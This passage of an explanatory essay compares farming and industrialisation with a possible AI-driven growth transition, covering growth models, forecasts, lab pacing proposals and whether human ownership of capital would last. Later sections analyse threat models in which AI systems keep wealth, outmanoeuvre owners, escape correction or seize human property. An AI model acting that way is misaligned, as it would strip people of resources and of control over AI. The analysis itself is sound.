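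Revolution and foreign war ended both policies. Austria began to promote industry after the revolutions of 1848. Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, and the next tsar freed the serfs and built railways. Russia's new industrial workers then did much of what Nicholas had feared. Their strikes helped force the tsar to accept an elected parliament in 1905, and the monarchy fell in 1917.

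The case histories support the theory less well than this summary suggests. Acemoglu and Robinson say that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas, but it built several, including the line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas ordered. They call their interpretations speculative, and Arslanov (2016) finds a systematic bias in how they interpret cases in their wider work on institutions. Their claim that British elites felt secure enough to let industry grow is also in tension with their account of why Britain extended the vote, in which the same elites feared revolution enough to share power in 1832.

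The industrial figures they cite, from Bairoch, are not decisive either. They show manufacturing per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Italy | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| Spain | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |

Austria-Hungary did no worse than Spain or Italy between 1800 and 1860, although some Italian rulers also opposed railways. By 1913, Russia had reached the same level as Japan, the theory's example of a government that embraced industry. Russia's slow start probably had deeper causes than one tsar's fears, because it lagged behind advanced economies throughout its history, as *New Russian Economic History* by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich finds.

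Allowing industry did not guarantee a ruler's survival. Germany's emperor governed one of the world's leading industrial powers, but he and the Austrian emperor lost their thrones within days of each other in November 1918, just after defeat in the First World War.

### Can one country refuse?

Russia could refuse to build railways, but it could not stop Britain and France from building them. A society that refuses a productive technology risks being overtaken by one that accepts it. Each society may therefore decide whether to adopt the technology without any of them choosing the overall result.

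The more societies there are, the less likely they are to all refuse a technology. If each of ten states independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). With 30 states it is 4%. Once one state accepts, the others have to decide again, this time with a stronger neighbour.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe used this argument in 2015 to defend a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. He thinks the amount of choice people have depends on scale. People in a single town or workshop may have a lot of choice over a few years, but economic and military competition removes many options over centuries.

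In England's wool trade, workers in Wiltshire and Gloucestershire resisted new machines especially strongly, and their region lost ground to Yorkshire, where manufacturers adopted more of the machines. The workers influenced what happened in their own towns but not how England as a whole made cloth.

But competition is stronger in some places than in others. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that governments adopt technology faster when they fear attack or coercion, and that this pressure varies over time. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships made that policy too dangerous. Pressure did not always lead to reform. China failed to modernise its state when Japan succeeded, a contrast that Haym and Motin (2025) examine in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*. China still survived as a country,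 so a society can fall behind for a long time without disappearing.

Societies with little contact could also develop in different directions. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but did not build carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them. *No True Scotland* collects cases of surprising differences between premodern technologies and argues that more paths were open than people usually assume. Such cases are weaker evidence about industrial countries, which could copy one another within a few decades.

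A government that controls a technology may also make itself less competitive. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different ideas. Central planning worked reasonably well when engineers knew what they had to build, but badly when nobody knew which idea would succeed.

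### Choices about who gained

Competition left governments more room to decide how people used machines. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and provided for inspectors to enforce the rules. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Some manufacturers warned that with shorter hours they would lose trade to foreign competitors, but British cotton production kept growing for decades.

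The laws may have had less effect than they seem to. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour was already declining because of better machines and rising incomes, and that the 1833 act only sped up the decline. Britain could also afford some extra cost because it was so far ahead of other countries, and Prussia and France soon passed child labour laws too. A country whose close rivals had no such laws might have found the cost harder to bear.

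The campaign against the slave trade was much more costly. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. It then used treaties, payments and its navy to make other countries stop. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years. Competition did not force Britain to resume the trade, partly because it had the world's strongest navy and could impose the ban on others.

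The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people can also influence which machines inventors develop. Some machines mainly replace workers, while others give them new tasks and make their labour more valuable. Which kind spreads depends partly on who has power. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, greatly sped up the removal of seeds from cotton. Planters in the American South responded by growing more cotton with slave labour, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Free workers who could bargain or leave might have shared in the gains.

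It is harder to show that choices about technology explain why British wages began to rise after 1840. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the rise partly to later industries that created new kinds of work, and partly to unions and political reform. Robert Allen argues that wages rose because investment eventually caught up with the new machines, which could have happened even if inventors had kept developing the same kinds of technology. Both processes may have contributed.

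Governments can also influence which firms profit from a technology. Frey credits American competition law with opening up markets that IBM (computers) and AT&T (telephones) had dominated, which made room for new software and internet businesses. The officials who enforced it did not need to predict what those businesses would invent.

### Could anyone steer the next one?

The researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas place these episodes in a longer history. They ask which forces best explain events at different times. Their answer is physics for ten billion years ago, mostly biological evolution for ten million years ago, and largely the spread of culture for early farming. None of these forces was directed at producing the next. Even cultural change was mostly blind at first, since people made cheese for thousands of years without knowing about bacteria.

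They think deliberate choice could eventually become the main force. In what they call the choice transition, people or other decision-makers would understand major new forces and accept or reject them before they became powerful. These decision-makers would need to predict the results, hold a lasting preference about the long-term future, and coordinate well enough to act on it. A well-informed democracy might manage this, since it would not require a single ruler.

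Their account is a way of organising history rather than a tested theory, and nobody can objectively measure how much of an event each force explains. But the three requirements help explain the past cases. Early farmers lacked all of them. Parliament could decide whether British factories used machines, but had little idea of the long-run results and no authority over France. The campaign against the slave trade came closer to meeting the requirements, because its supporters knew what they wanted to stop, campaigned for decades and had a navy to enforce the ban. They were also trying to stop ships, which are easier to intercept than knowledge of how to build a machine.

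Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think AI could help people predict the effects of their decisions and reach agreements, including any agreement to limit the pace of AI. But it could also strengthen competition until companies and governments had little freedom to pursue anything except growth, or concentrate power so that a small group made the choice for everyone else. Parliament deliberately chose to repeal the wool laws in 1809, but the workers who had asked it to enforce them had no vote.

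## How would an AI-driven transition differ from the earlier ones?

AI could cause a third growth transition if companies could buy workers as they buy machines. At present, a company can build a second factory, but it can't produce the people to run it. If AI and robots could do most of the work that people do now, the company could buy a workforce along with the factory and use the profits to build a third. An AI-driven growth transition is a large, lasting rise in the growth rate caused in this way. Unlike in the earlier transitions, human labour might no longer be needed, some of the winners might not be human, and the change might take years instead of generations. But people can see this transition coming, and they are already arguing about how fast it should go.

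### Machines that build machines

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, about ten times its current rate. The argument starts with the loop behind Roodman's growth equation, in which more people had more ideas, which raised output and fed still more people. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year without speeding up.

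AI could restore the loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which could do research as well as ordinary work. A textbook formula shows why it matters whether machines can replace people:

output = machines^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by 26%. If the new machines can also do the workers' jobs, labour doubles too, and so does output.

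Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider the extreme case in which machines can do everything that people can:

output = A × machines + B × people

Suppose people initially produce 60% of output, and the number of machines grows by 30% a year. People's share falls to about 10% after ten years and below 1% after twenty, even though they produce as much as before. The effect on wages is less clear. Wages could rise quickly if people still complemented machines even slightly, or fall if owners moved equipment from human workplaces to automated ones.

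Scarce land and minerals would not necessarily prevent this acceleration. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if these resources held growth back in proportion to that share, full automation could still make the economy grow more than ten times as fast.

Davidson concluded that growth above 30% was plausible but far from certain. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because ideas seem to be getting harder to find and slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers. All the experts in a survey he cites thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, though the survey had not prompted them to think about AI.

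### Weak links

The main objection to predictions of explosive growth is that a few tasks machines cannot do may hold back everything else. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should work on.

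A simple formula shows how strong this effect could be. It uses the same assumption about how tasks depend on one another as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, and it supposes that nobody changes jobs:

new output / old output = 1 / (share of other tasks + share of AI's tasks / speed-up)

If AI gets 100 times as much done in the tasks it takes over, the results are as follows.

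| Share of tasks that AI takes over | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times as large |
| 50% | 2 times as large |
| 90% | 9 times as large |
| 99% | 50 times as large |
| 100% | 100 times as large |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tenth of tasks. But if all the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, output with 90% of tasks automated would be about 50 times as large, rather than nine times. How much weak links matter therefore depends a good deal on how easily people can change jobs.

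Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a weak-links model to American data. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after that year. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model AI that improves AI and find much faster growth. In their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects very little from AI over ten years, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises his estimate.

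The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports predictions that 69 economists made between October 2025 and February 2026. They put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, meaning AI that could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots that could do nearly all industrial tasks. Even with such rapid progress, they expected growth no faster than that of the United States in the 1990s.

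| Forecast or scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity at most 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change | US output 1.6% higher in 2030 than without AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists' median | US growth of 2.5% a year by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | US growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | US growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
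| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change | US growth of 15% a year by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, every industry improves like computers | Infinite output around 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of other work is automated | Infinite output within six years |

Charles Jones co-wrote the papers behind four of these rows, and Anton Korinek co-wrote those behind three. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how soon the last tasks will be automated. Bayesian Investor (2026) says Jones still assumes too slow a pace, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

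Control also depends partly on which tasks are automated last. Physical work may be among them. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep a place in the economy, however much computing power there is, if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the last bottleneck will be checking what AI has done. That would leave people with a say over the results, but would also give every company a reason to check less than its competitors.

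### Where things stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research but had not visibly changed national economic growth. AI systems had found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them, and had rewritten a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such work to become cheap. If the computing cost of a task falls by three-quarters each year, a job that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years. They call the result cognitive industrialisation, because mental work would become a standard product that many suppliers could sell.

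In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, the company's AI model, was leading 26% of Anthropic's research under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

AI can take on much more of the work without speeding up progress by as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of Anthropic's new code by August, yet the company did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Weak links, the slow steps that limit overall progress, would produce this sort of gap.

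Outsiders can check little of this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

The American economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025, a normal rate. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's effects on the labour market were still "relatively muted" in national data. They thought the effects might stay small, or that a much larger change might have only just begun.

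These would be hard to tell apart in national figures at first. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion, which is only about 0.1% of the American economy. If a sector of that size tripled every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to national growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Growth could therefore look ordinary until shortly before it took off. But hardly any technology company with revenue above $1 billion has even doubled its revenue in a year, so several more triplings would be extraordinary.

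### Losers could join the winners

In both earlier transitions the winners were human, so people on the losing side could join them. The forager buried at Dragsholm took up farming, Japan copied Western industry, and the Duke of Marlborough married into a railway fortune. People cannot join a population of AI systems by marrying into it, or learn to copy themselves in an hour as an AI system could.

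At present, though, companies and other human institutions own all AI systems, so the first winners would probably be human too.

Human labour also stayed necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people always complemented machines in the past, so anyone who kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to work them. Robots and human-level AI could remove that shortage.

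Even partial automation could shift a lot of income to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which leaves out advances in robotics, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, so total pay is roughly unchanged (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.60) and nearly all the extra income goes to owners. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher.

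The third difference is speed. By Roodman's figures, world output grew about sevenfold between 1820 and 1950. During that time, Britain went from a Parliament run by landowners to one elected by all adults. At 30% growth a year, a sevenfold increase would take about seven and a half years, less than two full terms of a British Parliament. Jones and Tonetti's slower path would leave at least half a century to adjust.

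Genewein and colleagues think that if AI keeps accelerating, a series of transformations is more likely than a single one. Landowners had decades to learn how an industrial economy worked, but people living through a series of rapid transitions might still be adjusting to one when the next began.

A fast transition also requires AI to become more efficient, not just more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that more capable AI raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, but only greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth slows. According to the research group Epoch AI, extra researchers may also help less than simple models assume, because some research has to happen in sequence.

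### Arguing about the pace

AI companies are now proposing limits on their own technology before it has changed national growth rates, whereas nobody in 1760 proposed limiting the pace of the industrial revolution. The Decoder reported that Anthropic wants people to be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI if they need to.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligent AI can surpass people's capabilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

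OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure earlier that month based on perplexity (how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better). Companies would promise not to go below a certain score until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the companies' scores are not comparable. Models read text in small pieces, and Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict the same page equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250, the second model's average error per piece is 20% lower.

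Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan thinks this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models useful. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit and put more effort into the second stage.

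Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed principles for legislation. According to the outline in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself. Some critics doubt that such plans would restrain anyone. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's article, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

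Foresight gives people a better chance of steering the transition than early farmers had, but it can also speed the transition up. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who believe AI will transform society have a reason to race for first-mover advantage. An English mill owner in 1780 wanted to outsell his neighbours, but he did not think the winner might end up with most of the world economy.

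### Foragers, landowners, workers or horses

People who use history to predict what AI will do to humans usually cast them in one of four roles.

| Humans as | What the comparison predicts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers facing farmers | A faster-growing population takes most of the resources, and people keep what it cannot use or has not reached | AI systems act as a separate population with their own interests |
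| Landowners facing industrialists | People stay rich for generations, but their share of wealth shrinks and they eventually lose political control | Law and government continue to protect human property |
| Workers in industrial countries | People gain higher pay and more political power after a delay | Those in charge still need human work or cooperation |
| Horses facing engines | Demand for human work collapses | People have nothing to offer except their work |

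The comparison with foragers may overstate people's chances of keeping refuges from AI. Foragers kept deserts and frozen coasts because crops would not grow there, but solar panels work well in deserts, and data centres are easier to cool in the Arctic. However, people may have more control over AI than foragers had over farmers, because people design AI systems, choose how to train them and can, at least for now, switch them off.

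The comparison with landowners depends on who owns the machines and whether that ownership lasts. Full automation would end the need for human labour, which the comparison with workers depends on.

If machines take over people's work, people might protect themselves in ways that horses could not, such as by owning shares in the companies that make the machines or by voting to tax them. The economist Wassily Leontief's 1983 comparison of workers to horses leaves out most of these protections. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but about three million by 1960, after tractors and lorries took over their work.

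Trammell and Korinek add that total spending on horses has never come close to zero, because people still like to ride and race them. Customers may similarly prefer a human for childcare, sport or religious services. That could give people an income, but it would not necessarily give them any say in how the economy is run.

Several of these roles could apply at once, to different people. A retired couple with a large pension fund would be somewhat like the landowners, while a young translator with no savings would be more like the horse.

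### What can two cases predict?

An outside view based on two transitions is weak even if both cases point the same way. A standard rule for estimating a probability from a few cases, starting from no other knowledge, is

chance of the same outcome next time = (times it has happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

Humans were in control of the world economy after both transitions, so the rule gives a 75% chance that they will be after a third. But incumbents lost a large share of wealth or resources in both transitions, and this time humans as a whole might be the incumbents. If so, the same rule gives a 75% chance that humans will lose a large share. The answer depends on which description of the past seems relevant, and we can't determine that from the two cases.

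The cases are also not independent, because industry began in a farming society that already had states, landlords and markets, and later industrial countries copied Britain. The spread of farming is better evidence, since people began farming independently in at least half a dozen regions and foragers became a minority in most places where crops grew well. Hanson sometimes counts the appearance of humans as an earlier transition, but almost nothing is known about who held power before it.

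Choosing cases after the fact is another problem. The online essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that both transitions harmed most of the people who lived through them. To find more examples, the essayist asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological changes in history and then for their near-term effects. ChatGPT first listed benefits such as more food and stronger tools. The essayist then asked whether there was a plausible case that each change had harmed most of the people affected, and ChatGPT gave one for every change. The essayist acknowledges that this was a leading question, and also names vaccines and sanitation as changes that helped people almost immediately.

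The same essay raises the more basic objection that the right comparison may be the arrival of a smarter species. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe, and contributed only about 2% of the ancestry of people outside Africa today. Chickens control nothing, even though more than 20 billion of them are alive at any time.

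The comparison with gorillas and Neanderthals applies only if AI systems come to pursue goals of their own and people cannot correct them. Those species had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas AI companies constantly test and retrain their models. If that training fails, the comparison will be more useful than the history of landowners.

Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge can settle such arguments. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who think AI will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not, and trace much of the disagreement to beliefs about history that the forecasters already held. The two groups differ over whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal production and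 concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. He knew nothing about computers, so his forecast came entirely from his view of history.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey partly supports them. The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. But better evidence could still change their minds. Almost all the difference between the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues appears after 2027, so employment and growth figures from the next few years should make at least one scenario hard to defend.

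## Would owning capital keep humans in control?

People own all the world's capital today because the law does not let AI systems own shares, buildings or chips. If this were still true once AI did most of the work, people could live off profits, rents and interest, much as landowners lived off their tenants' farming. The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that this would keep people in control. He points out that landowners owned most of the capital and ran the government when industrialisation began, but lost their dominance within a century or two. He expects humans to lose their dominance too, growing much richer while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

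Even if Millidge is wrong about humans as a group, most people could end up with little or nothing. Humans together might own the whole economy while a few thousand families hold nearly all of it.

### Why ownership might last this time

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) begins with a simple model in which existing wealth produces new wealth for its owners. In this model, if everyone reinvested everything, a person with 1% of the world's wealth would keep that share forever.

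Fortunes have never lasted like this, mainly because the most valuable resource was people, whom investors could not own the way they owned capital. Someone with 1% of all capital received only about 0.3% of the world's income, since most income went to wages. Owners also paid taxes, and when they died, their money passed to heirs or managers who wanted different things.

AI could remove most of these obstacles. The new workers would be machines, which people can own. An owner could build a manager that shared his aims and never died. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the distribution of wealth would then largely stop changing. He also worried that much of the wealth might pass to machines with alien values before that happened.

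### Millidge's reasons, checked against the record

Millidge first argues that the form of capital changes. Landowners had farmland, but industry needed factories, railways and steam engines, which earned more and could expand much faster. The British figures support him, since farmland fell from about two-thirds of national wealth to almost nothing. But some landowners owned coal or the fields around growing cities, and Swedish counts and barons did well just by keeping their farms. Old capital held its value where the new economy needed it. In an AI economy, power stations might keep their value as coal mines did, while office blocks might lose theirs as poor farmland did.

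Millidge argues that investors who cannot tell which assets will matter cannot simply buy a little of everything, because much of the growth in a changing economy happens in new firms that do not yet sell shares to the public. British landowners had this problem. An act of 1720 made it hard to form a company with tradable shares, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1825. Most early cotton mills belonged to families or small partnerships that paid for new machines out of profits. Landowners could buy into industry much more easily once railway companies began selling shares.

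Today's investors can buy index funds, which hold shares in hundreds or thousands of publicly traded companies but leave out private ones. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. If private firms' capital grew by 20% a year and public firms' by 5%, public firms' share would fall from 81% to 23% in twenty years. Index funds get some of the private growth indirectly, because public companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI.

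Millidge says both that industry needed huge investments, which should have favoured landowners, and that many industrialists started with a small loan and grew from their own profits. Railways fit the first description and cotton mills fit the second. Building advanced AI is currently more like building a railway, since developers must raise a lot of money for data centres, and people with capital can ask for shares in return. If AI systems later start businesses that need little money, cotton mills will be the better comparison.

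However, these two problems only explain how some people lose wealth to others. The industrialists who overtook the landowners were human, and so are the owners of private AI companies. For humans as a group to lose their share, AI systems have to keep some of the gains for themselves.

### How wealth could leak to AI systems

Millidge thinks this would happen because owners can rarely tell how much their property is worth to the people who use it. Suppose three AI-run businesses want to rent the same amount of computing power, and would earn £100, £150 and £200 from it. An owner who knew this could charge each business the full amount it would earn and collect £450. If the owner has to set a single price, he can collect at most £300. At a price of £100, all three businesses rent and keep £150 between them, which they can use to buy their own computers.

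British landlords had this problem because they knew roughly what a field could yield but not what a mill could earn. But those who took royalties on coal shared in the growth without having to predict it. Shares in a company work similarly, because someone who owns a tenth of a business receives a tenth of whatever profit it pays out. Careful contracts can therefore reduce how much of the growth owners lose to others.

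The leak also requires AI systems that can keep money. A legal ban might not prevent this for long if owners find it useful to let AI systems manage their own budgets. In Rome, a slave's savings legally belonged to his master, but many masters let slaves run businesses and keep part of the profit because it made them work harder. Some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a modern route that starts with an automated investor running a fund without human managers and ends with companies controlled only by themselves.

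Christiano gave an early answer to arguments of this kind. If some of an owner's gains go to whoever happens to be in the right place, then being in the right place is profitable, and investors can own AI systems that do it. Money lost by one human owner would then go to another. This works as long as every AI system belongs to somebody and acts in that person's interest, which Millidge doubts.

### How fast would the human share fall?

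Millidge argues that even a 1% leak would shrink the human share geometrically, because AI systems would reinvest what they gained. That is true, but the decline could be extremely slow. Suppose humans start with everything, everyone reinvests all their income, and a fraction L of the yearly gain on human-owned capital goes to AI systems. If nothing leaks back, then

human share = (size of economy / starting size)^(−L)

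The human share halves every 1/L doublings of the economy, where L is the leak. That takes 100 doublings with a 1% leak and two with a 50% leak.

| Share of gains that leaks to AI | Human share after 100-fold growth | Human share after million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

A small leak would therefore leave humans with most of the wealth for a very long time. Millidge thinks incumbents probably receive less than half of the value from growth today, which would put the leak in the bottom row, but he gives no data for this. Much of the value incumbents don't receive goes to other people, and only the part that reached AI systems would count toward the leak.

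People also spend money, which could matter more than the leak. Suppose capital earns 30% a year, people spend a third of their income, and AI systems reinvest all of theirs. Human wealth then grows by 20% a year and AI-held wealth by 30%. If AI systems begin with 1% of all wealth, humans lose their majority after 46 years, by the dilution formula. They would be nearly 10,000 times richer by then, so they might be spending a far smaller share of their income, which would delay the loss. If the growth rates differed by only two percentage points, about the gap between British industrialists and gentlemen, humans would keep their majority for 230 years.

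AI systems might spend heavily too, depending on their goals. If they own nothing and receive none of the gains, the human share stays at 100% however fast the economy grows.

### Owners and their managers

Finally, Millidge argues that owning a business is different from controlling it. Managers know more about their company than shareholders do and care more about it, so shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would also think faster than human owners and might coordinate better with one another, so humans could lose practical control well before they lost legal ownership.

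Managers do not always take advantage of this. For centuries, great landowners employed stewards to run their estates, and they mostly kept ownership. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means found that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. The shareholders had lost control of these companies but still received dividends.

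Owners did much worse when they could not replace the manager. When the East India Company took over the collection of Bengal's taxes, it promised the Mughal emperor a yearly tribute, but it had its own army and stopped paying within ten years. Whether an AI manager would be more like a steward or the Company depends largely on whether the owners could still dismiss it.

If AI systems reliably served their owners, much of Millidge's argument would fail. If the landowners, who owned 70% of the capital, had also had 70% of the industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer, they would have heard about every promising cotton mill and had loyal people to run it. But the owners' share would still shrink if loyal AI systems were slower or more expensive than disloyal ones.

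Millidge adds that industrialists could keep much of the profit because few people had their skills, while plenty of landowners had sites to let. AI might shift the advantage to owners of capital. The blogger L Rudolf L argues in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that it has always been hard to buy exceptional talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, yet SpaceX beat it despite having much less money for most of its history. But anyone with enough chips could run copies of a brilliant AI researcher. An AI entrepreneur with a thousand identical competitors would have little power to demand a share of the profits, so the gains would go to whoever owned the chips.

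### Rich heirs with a smaller share

Although landowners' share of wealth and their hold on government declined, many of their heirs are still rich, and some British families still own their old estates. Critics of the comparison often point to these heirs, but their wealth is compatible with Millidge's argument. He expects human owners to prosper too, and says that a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

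A better reply is that landowners never shared a single interest. A landowner with coal under his fields gained from the growth of industry even if landowners as a class lost influence, so he had little reason to slow it. This explains why the class did not protect its position, but it is hardly reassuring about AI, because someone with shares in an AI company also gains from faster progress, even if that progress reduces the share of wealth that humans hold in total.

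Millidge thinks the way to avoid this is to prevent the creation of independent AI systems, meaning ones that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He sees little commercial reason to build them, since customers want AI that does as it is told. That may be too optimistic, because an AI system that can pursue a goal for years without supervision would be useful to many businesses and would have most of the skills it needed to work for itself.

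### Would AI systems respect property?

Everything so far assumes that property law survives, but *On owning galaxies* argues that it would not. Property depends on force, and a superintelligent AI would have more force than the courts and police. The Aztecs had plenty of gold but weaker weapons than the Spanish, so they lost the gold. AI systems might respect one another's property but not that of humans. They might also persuade people to sign their property away legally. Even an AI that cared about people might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* similarly argues that neither shares in AI companies nor billions of dollars would protect any human owner.

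In a reply to the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander described a scenario in which property survives, which he presented as one possibility among many. AI companies already train their models to follow written instructions, which include obeying the law. If that training succeeded, AI systems would have no reason of their own to abolish property. Governments and company leaders, who are mostly rich, would be unlikely to abolish it either, and a fast transition would leave little time to design a replacement.

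Guive Assadi offers a reason for even selfish AI systems to leave human property alone. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion, even though they could easily win the war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards, and the economy would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to seize human property, because any of them might be the next victim.

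History supports this argument less than Assadi suggests. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries in the 1530s and took their land, and the families who acquired it had little trouble keeping it. The Dukes of Bedford, among the richest British aristocrats in 1928, still own the site of Woburn Abbey. Rulers can rob one group without alarming everyone else if that group is easy to distinguish from the rest, and humans would be very easy to distinguish from AI systems.

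Assadi concludes from several colonial conquests that total confiscation is most likely when a much more powerful society arrives suddenly, as in Tasmania. Gradual mixing under shared laws should be safer. He expects AI to arrive gradually, and gives only a 5% to 10% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself without needing more chips. He accepts that his argument fails if one AI system becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, or if many AI systems can coordinate perfectly.

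But shared laws did not protect the Cherokee. By the 1830s they had commercial farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 they won a case in the Supreme Court. The army still removed most of them from their land in 1838. Assadi regards their removal as a mistake that harmed the United States, since it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises. That may be right, but people with a lot of power can withstand the harm from such mistakes.

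### Paying AI systems to keep the peace

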